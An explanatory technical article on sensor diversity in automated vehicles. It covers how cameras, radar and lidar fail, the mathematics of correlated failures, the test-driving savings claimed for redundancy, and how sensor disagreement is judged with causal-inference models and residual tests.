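# Sensor diversity and robustness: what disagreement and agreement between sensors show

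## Sensors, faults, and the difference between redundancy and diversity

Sensor diversity is the use of physically different ways of measuring the same surroundings, with the aim that a condition that spoils one measurement will not affect the others. Many automated cars, for example, cover the road ahead with a camera, a radar and a lidar (a laser scanner). Each of these ways of sensing is called a modality. Suppose a lorry throws mud onto the camera lens. The camera keeps sending pictures, but the mud hides a patch of the road and a pedestrian standing there. The radar and the lidar still receive echoes from the pedestrian, so a computer that compares the three sets of readings can detect that they disagree. The blockage is much harder to detect from the pictures alone. In *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles*, a paper from the chip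 maker Intel, Weast (2020) asks whether a car can still interpret its surroundings when mud covers the front camera or when large metal plates on the road confuse the radar.

### Camera, radar and lidar

A camera records the light a scene gives off or reflects. A lens focuses the light onto a chip of light-sensitive pixels, a mosaic of colour filters lets each pixel record one colour, and a processor turns the raw values into a picture. The picture shows lane markings, the colour of a traffic light, the text of a sign, and whether the shape at the kerb is a child or a post. But it is flat, so software has to estimate distances from its geometry. A camera gets too little light in the dark and too much from a low sun. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026), which catalogues faults in a car's outward-looking sensors, also lists condensation,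 raindrops and the loss of contrast in fog. Dirt usually arrives more slowly. *Occluded nuScenes* (2025), a collection of road pictures with artificial dirt on them, describes how mud splashes, dust and road debris build up on the lens and gradually cover parts of the view.

A radar transmits its own radio waves, in cars typically at 77 to 79 gigahertz (a wavelength of about four millimetres), and the echoes reveal how far away an object is, in which direction, and how fast it is approaching or receding. Darkness does not affect it, and rain and fog have little effect. But a radar gives a coarse outline at best, and CARIAD's *Why do modern cars need so many different sensors?* (2026), an explainer from Volkswagen's software company, points out that it cannot read the colour of a traffic light or interpret painted lane markings. A radar's main problem is too many echoes. Road furniture and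 other irrelevant objects produce clutter, which can hide a real obstacle. A wave may also bounce off a wall or guard rail on its way back, so that the radar registers a "ghost target" where nothing stands. Other cars' radars can interfere, and water or dirt on the radome, the plastic cover over the antenna, weakens the signal.

A lidar sends out laser pulses and, in the most common design, times their return. The timing has to be very fine, because light covers 300 metres and back in two microseconds. The lidar on the car that recorded the data for Possenti and colleagues' examples has 128 beams and a range of about 300 metres, and scans its surroundings ten times a second. Each returning pulse gives one point in space, and together the points form a three-dimensional map of surfaces, called a point cloud, which shows shapes and positions much more accurately than a camera or a radar can.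 A lidar works at night because it supplies its own light, but fog, rain, snow and road spray scatter that light, and mud or ice on the lidar's window blocks it. Very dark surfaces and wet asphalt return so little of the pulse that the road itself can be missing from the point cloud.

How quickly fog blinds a lidar is easy to work out roughly. Possenti and colleagues have written software that adds simulated faults to recorded sensor data, and in its fog model the strength of an echo falls by the factor

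exp(−2σr),

where r is the distance to the object and σ measures how much light the fog removes per metre. The 2 is there because the pulse crosses the fog twice. They tie σ to the ordinary meteorological visibility V by V = 3.912/σ. In fog with a visibility of 100 metres, σ is therefore about 0.039 per metre, and a car 50 metres ahead returns an echo with 2% of its clear-air strength. The formula serves them as a scale of severity and does not predict the range of any particular lidar, but it does show why a sensor with a nominal reach of 300 metres may be of little use at 50.

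### Fault, error and failure

Safety engineers have different words for the mud, the hole in the picture and a collision that might follow. The usual definitions come from ISO 26262, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard for the functional safety of road vehicles. In the 2018 edition, as Possenti and colleagues report it, a fault is an abnormal condition that may lead to the failure of an element (a part) or of the item (the whole system under analysis). An error is a discrepancy between a computed, observed or measured value and the correct one. A failure is the end of an intended behaviour because a fault has taken effect. For example, a cracked lens is a fault. If the crack makes a measured distance ten metres too long, that discrepancy is an error. If the car then brakes too late, its braking function has failed.

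Whether something is a fault or a failure depends on where one draws the boundary. The guidelines part of the standard (ISO, 2018) notes that a component-level failure is an item-level fault. To the camera maker, a camera that no longer delivers a usable picture has failed, but to the carmaker it is a faulty part, and the car has not failed as long as something else, such as an additional sensor, makes up for the loss.

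Mud and fog do not fit this scheme well. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, and a lidar in fog is still working as designed. The definitions leave a little room for such cases. According to Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions*, a glossary for users of its safety software, an error can come from unforeseen operating conditions as well as from a fault. But a separate standard, ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), covers these cases properly. It deals with systems that can behave dangerously even though they have no fault in the ISO 26262 sense. A limit to what the technology can do, such as a sensor's limited range, is a "performance insufficiency", and the circumstance that sets off the dangerous behaviour is a "triggering condition". Fog is therefore a triggering condition, and the lidar's short range in fog is the insufficiency it activates. ISO also gives the example of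 a sensor blocked by ice, which can lead to hazardous behaviour and require the driver to respond.

The division makes sense for deciding who has to fix what. It matters less for comparing sensors, because a camera picture that conflicts with the radar looks wrong whether the cause is a broken chip or a splash of mud. Possenti and colleagues use "fault" for both kinds because both corrupt the output. The word has the same wide sense below, covering dirt, glare and fog as well as dead pixels.

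### Silence and plausible error

A faulty sensor may stop sending data, or it may keep sending wrong data. The first case is easier because a simple timer can detect it, for example when the computer expects ten scans a second and receives none. The loss can still be serious. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) observes that ISO 26262 tacitly assumes a vehicle is safe once the faulty function is off, which is not true of a car that has to keep driving itself. But the car can respond to a detected loss, for instance by slowing down and relying on its remaining sensors.

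A timer does not detect a wrong value that looks plausible. For example, a lidar whose electronics have frozen may keep repeating its last good scan, which is flawless but old. The longest delay that Possenti and colleagues simulate for cameras and lidars is 0.8 seconds, in which a car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour covers 22 metres. A radar knocked one degree out of alignment still reports every object at the right distance and speed, but it places a car that is 100 metres ahead 1.7 metres to one side, about half the width of a lane. If the misalignment develops over months, through vibration or ageing, the readings never jump. Possenti and colleagues describe such gradual drifts as "particularly insidious", because the system keeps operating while its sensors slowly stop matching.

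The difference between the two cases can depend on the software behind the sensor. In the same simulator, a lidar or radar whose data stream has stopped gives an empty scan, but a camera whose stream has stopped keeps its last good image. That image shows road the car has already passed, and it hides an interruption that should be obvious.

Mud can produce either result. A thick layer over the whole lens gives a uniformly dark picture, which software can easily flag. A thin film or a single clod can hide an object and still leave a picture that looks normal, because an empty stretch of road is an ordinary sight. Checking the picture for blur, or for spots that stay still while the road moves, catches some of these cases but probably not all. Missing an object is also more dangerous than reporting one that is not there. Weast calls the first mistake a false negative and the other a false positive,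 and treats false negatives as the main safety concern. A false positive may make the car brake for no reason, but this causes no crash if the drivers behind are keeping their distance.

### Redundancy and diversity

The obvious remedy is a second source. Electropedia's entry *redundancy* (2015), in the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines redundancy as "provision of more than one means for performing a function". The definition doesn't require the means to differ, and often they don't. Diversity is a form of redundancy that adds this requirement. Electropedia's entry *diverse redundancy* (2015) describes it as carrying out redundant functions "by different designs or resources" to make common-cause failures (several parts failing from one shared cause) less likely.

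Forward-facing cameras often sit behind the windscreen, and ISO mentions that the windscreen's optical properties can affect a camera's safety. Suppose a carmaker mounts a second camera beside the first. If the chip in the first camera burns out, the second takes over. If mud covers the glass in front of both, both lose sight of a pedestrian, and their pictures match. Now suppose the carmaker puts a radar behind the bumper instead. Mud on the windscreen doesn't affect the radar, because it sits elsewhere and uses a different kind of wave. Wet mud on the bumper might weaken its signal, but that would take a separate splash. The radar's typical problems, clutter and ghost targets, don't affect a camera.

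Using different kinds of sensor adds hardware cost and also limits how much the sensors can check each other. Two cameras can check each other on everything a camera measures, including the colour of a traffic light, but a camera and a radar can do so only on what both measure, which is mostly whether there is an object ahead, where it is and how it moves. CARIAD notes that when the camera is not working, the radar cannot read road signs. A designer who wants a check on the camera therefore has to choose between a second sensor that measures the same things but shares the camera's weaknesses, and one that has different weaknesses but measures only some of the same things.

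Using different sensors also doesn't bring the full benefit if the software needs all of them to work. Weast describes the traditional design as merging camera, radar and lidar into a single channel. Their fields of view overlap, but the system needs all three to build an accurate model of the road, so mud on one lens can undermine the whole system. Weast's alternative is to use two separate channels, for example one with only cameras and one with radar and lidar, either of which could drive the car alone.

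If two sensors measure the same thing and their readings differ by more than normal measurement noise, at least one of them is wrong. If their readings agree, both are probably right, and their agreement is stronger evidence when the sensors are less likely to make the same mistake.

The first statement is stronger than the second. It is close to plain logic, since two incompatible values cannot both be true, whereas the second is only probable. An example from ISO (2018), the vocabulary of ISO 26262, illustrates both. A system compares two temperature sensors, treats a difference of 5 °C or more as a fault, and then switches to a safe state. If only one sensor reads 8 °C too low, the comparison detects the fault. If both read 8 °C too low, the difference is zero and the system keeps operating.

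Long before there were electronic sensors, sailors had a rule that a ship should carry one chronometer or three, but never two. A chronometer is a precise clock that keeps the time of a known place, and a navigator finds the ship's longitude by comparing that time with local time as given by the sun. An error of one minute shifts the result by a quarter of a degree, or 15 nautical miles at the equator. If two chronometers disagree, the navigator knows that one is wrong but not which one. With three, the one that disagrees with the other two is probably wrong. Engineers later built both arrangements into machines. The 1ESS telephone exchange ran duplicate hardware and compared the results, and the computers of the Space Shuttle settled disagreements by vote. The modern name for the navigator's routine is *redundancy management*, which Electropedia (2017) describes as checking that redundant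 systems agree "and, if not, ensuring a safe condition". Two systems can be enough for this, even when nobody can tell which is at fault. However, the sailors' rule covers only the number of clocks, not their kind. Three chronometers of the same make in the same cabin are exposed to the same heat and damp, so they can all run slow together.

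## What it means for sensors to fail differently

Sensor failures are independent when learning that one sensor has failed doesn't change the probability that another has failed. For example, a burnt-out chip in a camera gives no reason to doubt the radar. Other failures are related. A navigator who finds one of three identical chronometers running slow has reason to suspect the other two, and glare in one of two neighbouring cameras makes glare in the other almost certain.

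The independence of two sensors depends on whether their mistakes coincide, especially their misses. Matching readings don't count against independence, because two good sensors observing the same road should agree.

### The probability of a joint failure

Suppose two sensors each miss one pedestrian in a thousand. If their failures are independent, the probabilities multiply, and both sensors miss the same pedestrian once in a million encounters. This reduction in missed pedestrians is the main appeal of redundancy.

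Dependent failures need one more number. Let X be 1 when the first sensor fails and 0 when it works, and let Y do the same for the second. XY is then 1 only when both fail, so its average is the probability of a joint failure. Take away p², the value under independence, and the remainder is the covariance of X and Y. Divide that by p(1 − p), the variance of each, and the result is the error correlation ρ, which lies between −1 and 1 and is 0 for independent failures. Solving for the joint failure gives

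P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p).

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, use this relation to work out how much testing redundancy can save. For p = 0.001 it gives these values:

| Error correlation ρ | Joint failures per million encounters | Chance that the second sensor has failed if the first has |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 11 | 1.1% |
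| 0.25 | 251 | 25% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 100% |

The last column is p + ρ(1 − p), so for rare failures ρ is approximately the chance that the second sensor has failed when the first has. A correlation of 0.01, which researchers in most sciences would treat as zero, makes joint failures eleven times as common as they would be if the sensors failed independently. At 0.25, adding the second sensor makes a complete miss only four times rarer, instead of a thousand times rarer.

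The correlation ρ can be only slightly negative in this case, because the probability that both sensors fail cannot be less than zero. The lower limit of ρ is −p/(1 − p), or about −0.001. If the two sensors have different failure rates, the probability that both fail is p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

### Situations that are hard for every device

Two cameras whose makers share no parts, software or staff can still fail together, because both look at the same road. A pedestrian in dark clothes at the edge of the headlights is hard for any camera to pick out.

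Eckhardt and Lee (1985) turned this observation into a model. They were thinking of software, and of a scheme called N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the finished versions vote on each answer. Let θ(x) be the probability that a program fails on input x, where the program is a random pick from all those that competent teams might have written. θ(x) measures how difficult x is. Two teams that work separately produce two separate picks, so both programs fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

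P(one fails) = E[θ] and P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the value under independence. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which is never negative. Separately written programs therefore fail together more often than independence would predict, unless every input is equally difficult. In the earlier formula, ρ is Var(θ) divided by p(1 − p). For sensors, x is a situation on the road, and the "program" is a camera and the software that interprets its pictures. Separate development makes the failures independent within each situation, but not over a whole journey, because a journey mixes easy situations with hard ones.

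A year later, Knight and Leveson (1986) published an experiment in which students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether simulated radar echoes come from a threatening object. Each version ran on the same million test cases. Six versions never failed, and the average failure rate was about 0.7 in a thousand. Yet in 1,255 cases two or more versions failed together, roughly ten times as many as their individual failure rates would produce if the versions failed independently. In two of those cases, eight failed at once. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026), a paper about groups of AI systems that check one another, cites the experiment as a reason why "diversity must be measured rather than assumed".

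Programs written by AI models behave much the same way. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) summarises two recent studies. In one, a majority vote among three AI-written versions cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In the other, mixing different models made failures less correlated, but reliability improved less than half as much as it would have if the failures had been independent.

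### Different methods, different hard situations

Eckhardt and Lee's result looks like bad news for redundancy of any kind, but it rests on the assumption that all versions find the same inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989) dropped that assumption. If method A has difficulty θ_A(x) and method B has difficulty θ_B(x), then

P(both fail) = E[θ_A θ_B] = p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. It is negative when situations that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. The two methods then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. This is the theoretical case for combining a camera with a radar rather than with a second camera.

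An invented example shows the size of the effect. The numbers are the probability that a sensor misses an object in each of three conditions:

| Condition | Share of driving | Camera | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | 80% | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Glare | 10% | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Metal clutter | 10% | 0.001 | 0.1 |

Each sensor has the same overall failure probability, 0.0109, so average failure rates don't distinguish them. If failures were independent, two sensors would fail together with probability 0.0109², or about 12 in 100,000. Two cameras fail together about 1 time in 1,000, almost entirely because of glare, which contributes 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1. For a camera and a radar, glare and clutter each contribute 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.001, for a total of about 2 in 100,000. The camera and radar therefore fail together about a sixth as often as independent sensors would, and about a fiftieth as often as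 two cameras. The correlations behind these differences are small, at 0.08 for the two cameras and −0.009 for the mixed pair.

The figure for the two cameras is still optimistic, because it treats their failures in glare as independent. Two cameras of the same model, side by side and facing the same sun, may well fail on exactly the same objects. The joint failure rate would then be about 1 in 100, and the second camera would give no protection against this kind of failure.

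The figure for the mixed pair is also sensitive to small changes in driving conditions. If 1% of the driving moves from the clear road to a condition in which each sensor misses one object in ten, that condition adds 10 joint failures per 100,000 objects (0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1), and joint failures become six times as common. So even a rare condition that impairs both sensors can greatly reduce the benefit of mixing modalities.

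Sensors that work on different principles can still fail together. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe how BMW assessed its first system that lets a driver look away from the road, which works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres an hour. They note that the software for both radar and lidar sometimes has trouble distinguishing a stationary object from the background, so both can miss the same obstacle. In their view, using different sensor principles can often minimise the influence of common factors but cannot entirely eliminate it.

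### The saving in test driving

Carmakers have a practical reason to hope that sensors fail independently, because proving that a car is safe takes so much driving. Suppose society will accept one fatal mistake in N hours. A car that makes fatal mistakes at exactly that rate has a 37% chance of driving N hours without one, so a clean record over N hours is weak evidence of safety. For 95% confidence, the car has to drive about 3N hours without a fatal mistake.

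In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, set N at a billion hours. They start from a human rate of about one fatality per million hours and ask for a car a thousand times safer. American drivers would need to number 3.3 million to cover a billion hours in a year. If two channels can each detect every danger and their failures are independent, a joint failure rate of 1/N requires only that each channel fail no more than once in √N hours. That is about 32,000 hours, which a modest fleet can drive.

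Their own scheme is a little more elaborate. Three subsystems, each using a different technology, vote on whether the situation is dangerous, and the majority decides. They do not require exact independence, only that the probability of two subsystems failing together is at most c times the product of their separate failure probabilities. If each subsystem has a probability of at most p of missing a danger, and the same for reporting a danger that isn't there, then the vote goes wrong with probability at most

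6cp².

If c is near 1, p can be as high as about 1.3 in 100,000 and still meet a target of one in a billion. This reduces the testing needed from on the order of 10⁹ hours to 10⁵.

Weast makes the same argument for a camera channel backed by a radar-and-lidar channel. If each channel goes 10⁴ hours between failures that matter for safety, and the channels fail independently, the system goes 10⁸ hours between joint failures, ten times the goal of 10⁷. Weast estimates that a hundred test cars could prove the 10⁴ hours in a few months.

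The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on c. An allowance of "c times" is stricter than it sounds, because for rare failures c is about 1 + ρ/p. At p = 1.3 in 100,000, a correlation of 0.01 makes c almost 800. With that same correlation, Weast's two channels would fail together about once in a million hours, ten times as often as the goal allows. Gottschalk and colleagues reach a similar result for the number of labelled camera pictures needed to test a car's perception software in Germany. On their most favourable assumptions, a direct test would take 1.5 trillion pictures. Two independent subsystems would reduce that to 52 million, but a correlation of 0.01 would raise it again to 37 billion.

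Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues base their case for a c near 1 on physics. They say bad weather affects a camera but not a radar, while metal objects confuse a radar but not a camera. They concede that fog, rain and snow affect both camera and lidar, but the camera misses objects, while the lidar reports ghosts, objects that aren't there, because droplets reflect its pulses. Since their analysis counts misses and ghosts separately, they consider approximate independence likely even for this pair. They add that a car whose lidar reports danger everywhere will slow down, so a mistake in fog does less harm.

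The argument that cameras and radar fail differently is plausible. It is weaker for cameras and lidar because fog also dims lidar echoes, so lidar misses objects just as cameras do. In either case, physics can show that the correlation between failures is small, but can hardly show that it is below one in ten thousand.

Werling and colleagues at BMW use independence more cautiously, assuming it only for "this first analysis" and later replacing it. In their illustration, three sensors are tested with 1,000 pedestrians and miss none, one and two of them respectively. The car brakes if at least two sensors detect a pedestrian. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that this vote misses a pedestrian is 1.1 in 100,000, after a small allowance for the limited data. Supporting that figure with a direct test would take about 100,000 successful stops, 100 times the number of pedestrians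 used here. A correlation of 0.01 between each pair of sensors would make the failure probability three to six times as high, depending on how often all three fail at once.

### Correlation between neural networks

Whether sensors fail differently depends only partly on their physics. In a modern car, a neural network interprets each sensor's data, and two networks may share weaknesses even when their sensors do not.

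Gottschalk and colleagues tested this on small picture-recognition tasks. They trained pairs of networks to read handwritten letters and recorded how often both got the same letter wrong. The correlation between their errors was 0.71 when the networks had the same training data and 0.58 when they had separate training data. Adding a layer to one network, or starting the training from different random values, made almost no difference. On small photographs of animals and vehicles, the correlation was about 0.74 with the same training data and 0.65 with separate data.

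When the researchers sorted the letters by how uncertain the two networks were, the correlation was almost exactly 1 in the groups where both were most confident, and between 0.25 and 0.45 in the least confident group. So when both networks were very confident and one was wrong, the other tended to be wrong too. Some of these letters may have been mislabeled, or may have looked like a different letter to anyone.

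Larger differences in method do seem to help. Li, Sarna and Lin found in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) that two convolutional networks (the usual kind for pictures) made strongly correlated errors on the photographs, but their errors correlated only weakly with those of other kinds of model trained on the same photographs. Adding a layer to a network is a smaller change, which may explain why it did not help in the earlier study. However, Li and colleagues did not try to make their models accurate, and inaccurate models can be wrong in many different ways.

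One can also train networks to disagree, as Gottschalk and colleagues did by adding a penalty for making the same mistake as the other network. A mild penalty lowered the correlation to around 0.5 and raised the accuracy of the pair by almost one percentage point. A severe penalty lowered the correlation below 0.3, but the average accuracy of the single networks fell from 91% to about 72%. Adding mistakes that the other network doesn't make is an easy way to lower correlation.

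The experiment that came closest to using different sensors used three-dimensional digits. Five networks each looked at the same digit from a different angle, and the average correlation between their errors was about 0.25. This was much lower than for networks given identical pictures, but still far too high for the square-root argument to apply. All five networks were wrong at once about 3% of the time. Given their individual error rates, this would have happened about 0.1% of the time if their errors were independent.

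These were toy tasks, and the five "sensors" were five views of one shape. Gottschalk and colleagues say that the results do not carry over directly to camera, lidar and radar, which differ far more. The experiments still count against assuming by default that networks doing the same job are independent.

### Measurements on real sensors

Figures for real sensors are scarce. Most studies of sensor faults impair one sensor at a time, and Possenti and colleagues found in their review that researchers had considered compound faults only marginally. However, *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Jaber and colleagues, 2026) now provides a large count for camera and lidar. The researchers ran one detection program on camera pictures and another on lidar scans from nuScenes, a public collection of road recordings. They recorded which of the two programs, if either, found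 each of 187,544 human-labelled objects. The last two columns of the table below apply the joint-failure formula to their counts.

| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Both would miss if independent | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All objects | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% | 0.40 |
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 0.16 |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% | 0.29 |
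| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% | 0.36 |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% | 0.51 |

Camera and lidar both have difficulty with distant objects, which cover few pixels and return few laser pulses. But their failures are also correlated within each band of distance, so they must share other difficulties. A parked van, for instance, can hide most of a pedestrian from both sensors.

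The same data also show the pattern that Littlewood and Miller had in mind. The camera alone found 16.8% of the traffic cones but only 2.9% of the trucks. A cone is small and returns few lidar pulses, but its shape and colour stand out in a picture. A truck returns enough pulses for the lidar to find it at long range. The correlation is about 0.31 for pedestrians and 0.51 for trucks. So the two sensors have some different weaknesses, but their shared weaknesses matter more in these recordings.

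The correlation of 0.40 comes from common failures, so it doesn't show how strongly the very rare, dangerous ones coincide. The miss rates are so high because the count includes distant and half-hidden objects and treats each moment separately, whereas a car follows an object over many moments. An object also counted as missed if a program placed it too far from its true position. Both programs had learned from the same recordings, which probably raised the correlation. The results also don't separate good weather from bad.

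That study did not include radar. *CLOCs-R* (2026), which adds radar to camera and lidar for detecting distant cars, offers some indirect evidence. The camera software produced a confident and well-placed detection for 97% of real cars within 30 metres, but for only 8% of those between 100 and 200 metres away. Radar waves reach much further than 200 metres, but in this data radar made up only slightly for the camera's misses at that range. There was a radar echo near 62% of the real cars that the lidar program reported, and also near 39% of the program's false alarms.

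Two sensors can have correlated errors even if they are inaccurate in different directions. A camera, for example, measures direction well and distance badly, and a radar is often the other way round, but this difference does not show that their errors are independent. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives a counterexample in which the directions of the two sources' largest errors are exactly perpendicular, yet the first component of one source's error has a correlation of 90% with the first component of the other's. Testing for independence requires comparing the errors of both sensors at the same moments.

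### Proving that the correlation is low

That comparison requires a lot of data. The square-root argument works only if the correlation between two channels is no larger than about 1/√N. A correlation estimated from n observations has a standard error of about 1/√n. As Gottschalk and colleagues point out, showing that the correlation is small enough therefore takes about N observations, as many as the direct test that redundancy was supposed to replace. This is because a joint failure is meant to happen once in N hours, so its rate can't be measured in much less time than that.

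This rules out a purely statistical proof, but not one that uses knowledge of why sensors fail. In the invented example with glare and clutter, testers wouldn't have to wait for a joint failure. They would only need to measure how often each sensor fails in glare, where failures are common, and how much of the driving takes place in glare.

Werling and colleagues do this on a larger scale with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each effect has a probability that depends on its causes. In one simplified example, the distance at which each of the three sensors detects a vehicle blocking part of the lane depends on that vehicle's position and angle and on the car's own speed. The sensors' results are independent only once these causes are fixed, as in the models of Eckhardt and Lee and of Littlewood and Miller. Data from customers' cars show how often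 each combination of causes occurs, and staged encounters on a test track show how the sensors perform in situations too rare to wait for. BMW also trains the networks for camera, lidar and radar on separate data to make simultaneous failures less likely.

The weak point is now the list of causes. If an important one is missing, the model treats the sensors as more independent than they are, and nothing in its output reveals the mistake. Werling and colleagues start with causes suggested by experts and test them on the track in systematically varied combinations, because some causes only matter together. They also keep weak causes that affect several sensors at once, since these can matter more than a strong cause that affects only one.

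A cruder method needs no list. It lets the probability of failure vary from one situation to the next, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, and describes the variation with a standard curve, the beta distribution, though someone still has to specify how much variation there is. Engineers call this the beta-binomial model. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, mention it as the alternative to the ordinary binomial model, which assumes independence.

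Betschinske and colleagues, in a joint project of the Technical University of Darmstadt and the car supplier Continental, compare ten ways of reducing test driving. Redundancy rates well on whether testers can calculate the saving, and ISO 21448 describes the approach. It rates poorly on another criterion because ruling out shared weaknesses requires full knowledge of the system's inner workings. They conclude that none of the ten can fully replace driving on real roads.

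## Disagreement as a sign of error

A disagreement between two sensors is evidence of an error even if nobody has shown that the sensors fail independently. Independence affects how often an error leads to a disagreement, since two cameras behind the same muddy glass will rarely contradict each other. But once the readings do conflict, the argument is short:

1. Two sensors measure the same quantity at the same time.
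2. Their readings differ by more than normal noise allows.
3. So at least one of the readings is wrong.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but in a moving car either premise can be false. The sensors may then both be working properly, and the fault may be in the comparison between them.

### Whether the sensors measure the same thing

Two sensors can disagree even when both work. Suppose a camera puts the car ahead at 40 metres and a radar puts it at 46. The radar echo may have come from a van in the next lane, which the software wrongly paired with the car. Even when the pairing is right, the sensors may measure the distance to different parts of a vehicle. A camera estimates the distance to the visible rear of a lorry, while the strongest radar echo can come from a metal part several metres further forward. Sensors may also disagree because they are mounted in different places.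 A lidar on the roof may detect a child over a parked car that blocks the view of a camera lower down.

Late measurements cause similar trouble. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a Stanford textbook, give the example of a radar measurement that reaches the computer 30 milliseconds after it is taken. A car approaching an obstacle at 30 metres a second covers 0.9 metres in that time. In another example, satellite positions arrive 300 milliseconds late, during which a car at the same speed would travel 9 metres. Their remedy is to stamp each measurement with the time the sensor took it and to keep a short history, so that the computer can apply a late measurement to the correct moment.

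Software that compares a lidar with a camera needs their relative position and orientation to work out where each lidar point should appear in the image. *Auditing Targetless Camera-LiDAR Extrinsic Correction before Recursive Use* (2026) notes that engineers usually estimate this alignment once and then treat it as constant, although vibration and repeated heating and cooling shift it. If the alignment has shifted by half a degree, the lidar points from a pedestrian 60 metres away land half a metre to one side, roughly a body's width. The sensors then disagree, even though each may be measuring accurately in its own frame of reference.

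Disagreement between sensors therefore supports a slightly wider conclusion, that something is wrong with a reading, a clock, the alignment or the pairing. This can be useful in itself. Possenti and colleagues recommend comparisons between modalities for calibration faults in particular, and checks on time stamps and frame sequences for software faults that produce missing or stale frames.

Sensors that are working properly also disagree often. In the count by Cao and colleagues, with no faults introduced, 8.6% of the objects were found only by the camera program and 22.4% only by the lidar program. The two therefore disagreed about the existence of 31% of all objects, and of 24% even within ten metres. People had labelled every object as real, so one program was wrong each time, but these errors were mostly ordinary misses, and a monitor that raised an alarm at each of them would be useless.

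A monitor therefore needs an estimate of how much disagreement is normal in a given place. Cao and colleagues built something similar, a map of the ground around the car that uses distance, direction and lidar point density to predict how reliably each sensor finds objects at each location. They use it to weight the sensors. The map could also help a monitor ignore a missed cone at 60 metres but react to a missed truck at 15.

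### One source or two

People face the pairing problem whenever they see and hear something at once. A ventriloquist moves a puppet's mouth in time with the words, and the audience hears the voice come from the puppet. *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception* (Körding, Beierholm and colleagues, 2007) models how a perceiver weighs the possibility that a sight and a sound share a source against the possibility that they don't.

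Let x_V be the position at which the perceiver sees a flash and x_A the position at which the perceiver hears a noise. Each is the true position plus some random error. C is the number of sources. Bayes' rule then gives

P(C = 1 | x_V, x_A) = L₁p / (L₁p + L₂(1 − p)),

where p is the probability of a common source before the perceiver has seen or heard anything, and L₁ and L₂ measure how well one source and two sources explain the observations:

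L₁ = ∫ p(x_V | s) p(x_A | s) p(s) ds

L₂ = ∫ p(x_V | s) p(s) ds × ∫ p(x_A | s) p(s) ds.

In L₁ a single position s has to account for both observations, so L₁ drops quickly as they move apart. The distance between them doesn't directly affect L₂, where each observation has its own source.

Körding and colleagues tested the model on nineteen people, who saw flashes and heard bursts of noise at five positions and reported where each had come from. The model explained 97% of the variation in the answers, compared with 56% for a model that always merges sight and sound. On average, the fitted errors had a standard deviation of 2.1 degrees for vision and 9.2 degrees for hearing, and p was 0.28. The perceiver's expectation of where a source would be, p(s), was centred straight ahead, with a fitted standard deviation of 12.3 degrees.

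These averages give a rough idea of how strong a disagreement is as evidence. If the flash appears straight ahead and the noise seems to come from the same spot, the probability of a common source is 39%. It falls to 31% if the noise seems to come from 10 degrees away, and to 14% at 20 degrees. A gap of 10 degrees changes little because hearing is often wrong by that much. A disagreement between a machine's sensors is likewise weak evidence if one of the two is imprecise.

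A second clue, such as timing, helps show whether two signals come from the same event. In *Crossmodal interaction of flashes and beeps across time and number*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used an illusion in which two beeps make a single flash look like two. People counted the flashes correctly in 43% of trials when the first beep came with the flash, and in 78% when the two were half a second apart, as one would expect if they had stopped treating the beeps and the flash as one event. Car software can combine clues in the same way. If a radar echo is at the same distance as a car in the camera picture, but is moving away while the car is getting closer, the echo probably comes from something else.

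The original model also assumes that the noise of each sense is the same everywhere. Liu, Holland and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Distilling noise characteristics and prior expectations in multisensory causal inference*, with fifteen people who each completed 3,000 trials. They found that errors grow away from the straight-ahead direction and then level off, and that they are larger when sight and sound are presented together than when either is presented alone. The same assumption can mislead engineers, because a camera's error in judging distance grows with the distance, so an error measured at 20 metres is too small an estimate for 80 metres.

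Körding's perceiver estimates the sound's position by averaging the merged and separate estimates, weighted by their probabilities, so the influence of vision fades out gradually. *BCI Toolbox* (Zhu, Beierholm and Shams, 2024) describes an alternative in which the perceiver picks the more probable explanation and acts on it alone. Fault monitors in machines mostly work this way, with a fixed threshold.

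### The residual test

A residual test is the usual way to set the threshold. For example, the camera may read 40 metres, with a standard deviation of 2 metres, and the radar 46 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres.

1. Subtract one reading from the other. The residual is 6 metres.
2. Work out how large the residual normally is when both sensors work. The variances of independent errors add up, so the variance is 2² + 0.5² = 4.25, and the expected spread is its square root, 2.06 metres.
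3. Divide the squared residual by that variance: 36/4.25 ≈ 8.5.
4. Compare the result with a threshold. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the squared ratio follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. Two working sensors then exceed 6.63 in 1% of comparisons and 10.83 in 0.1%.

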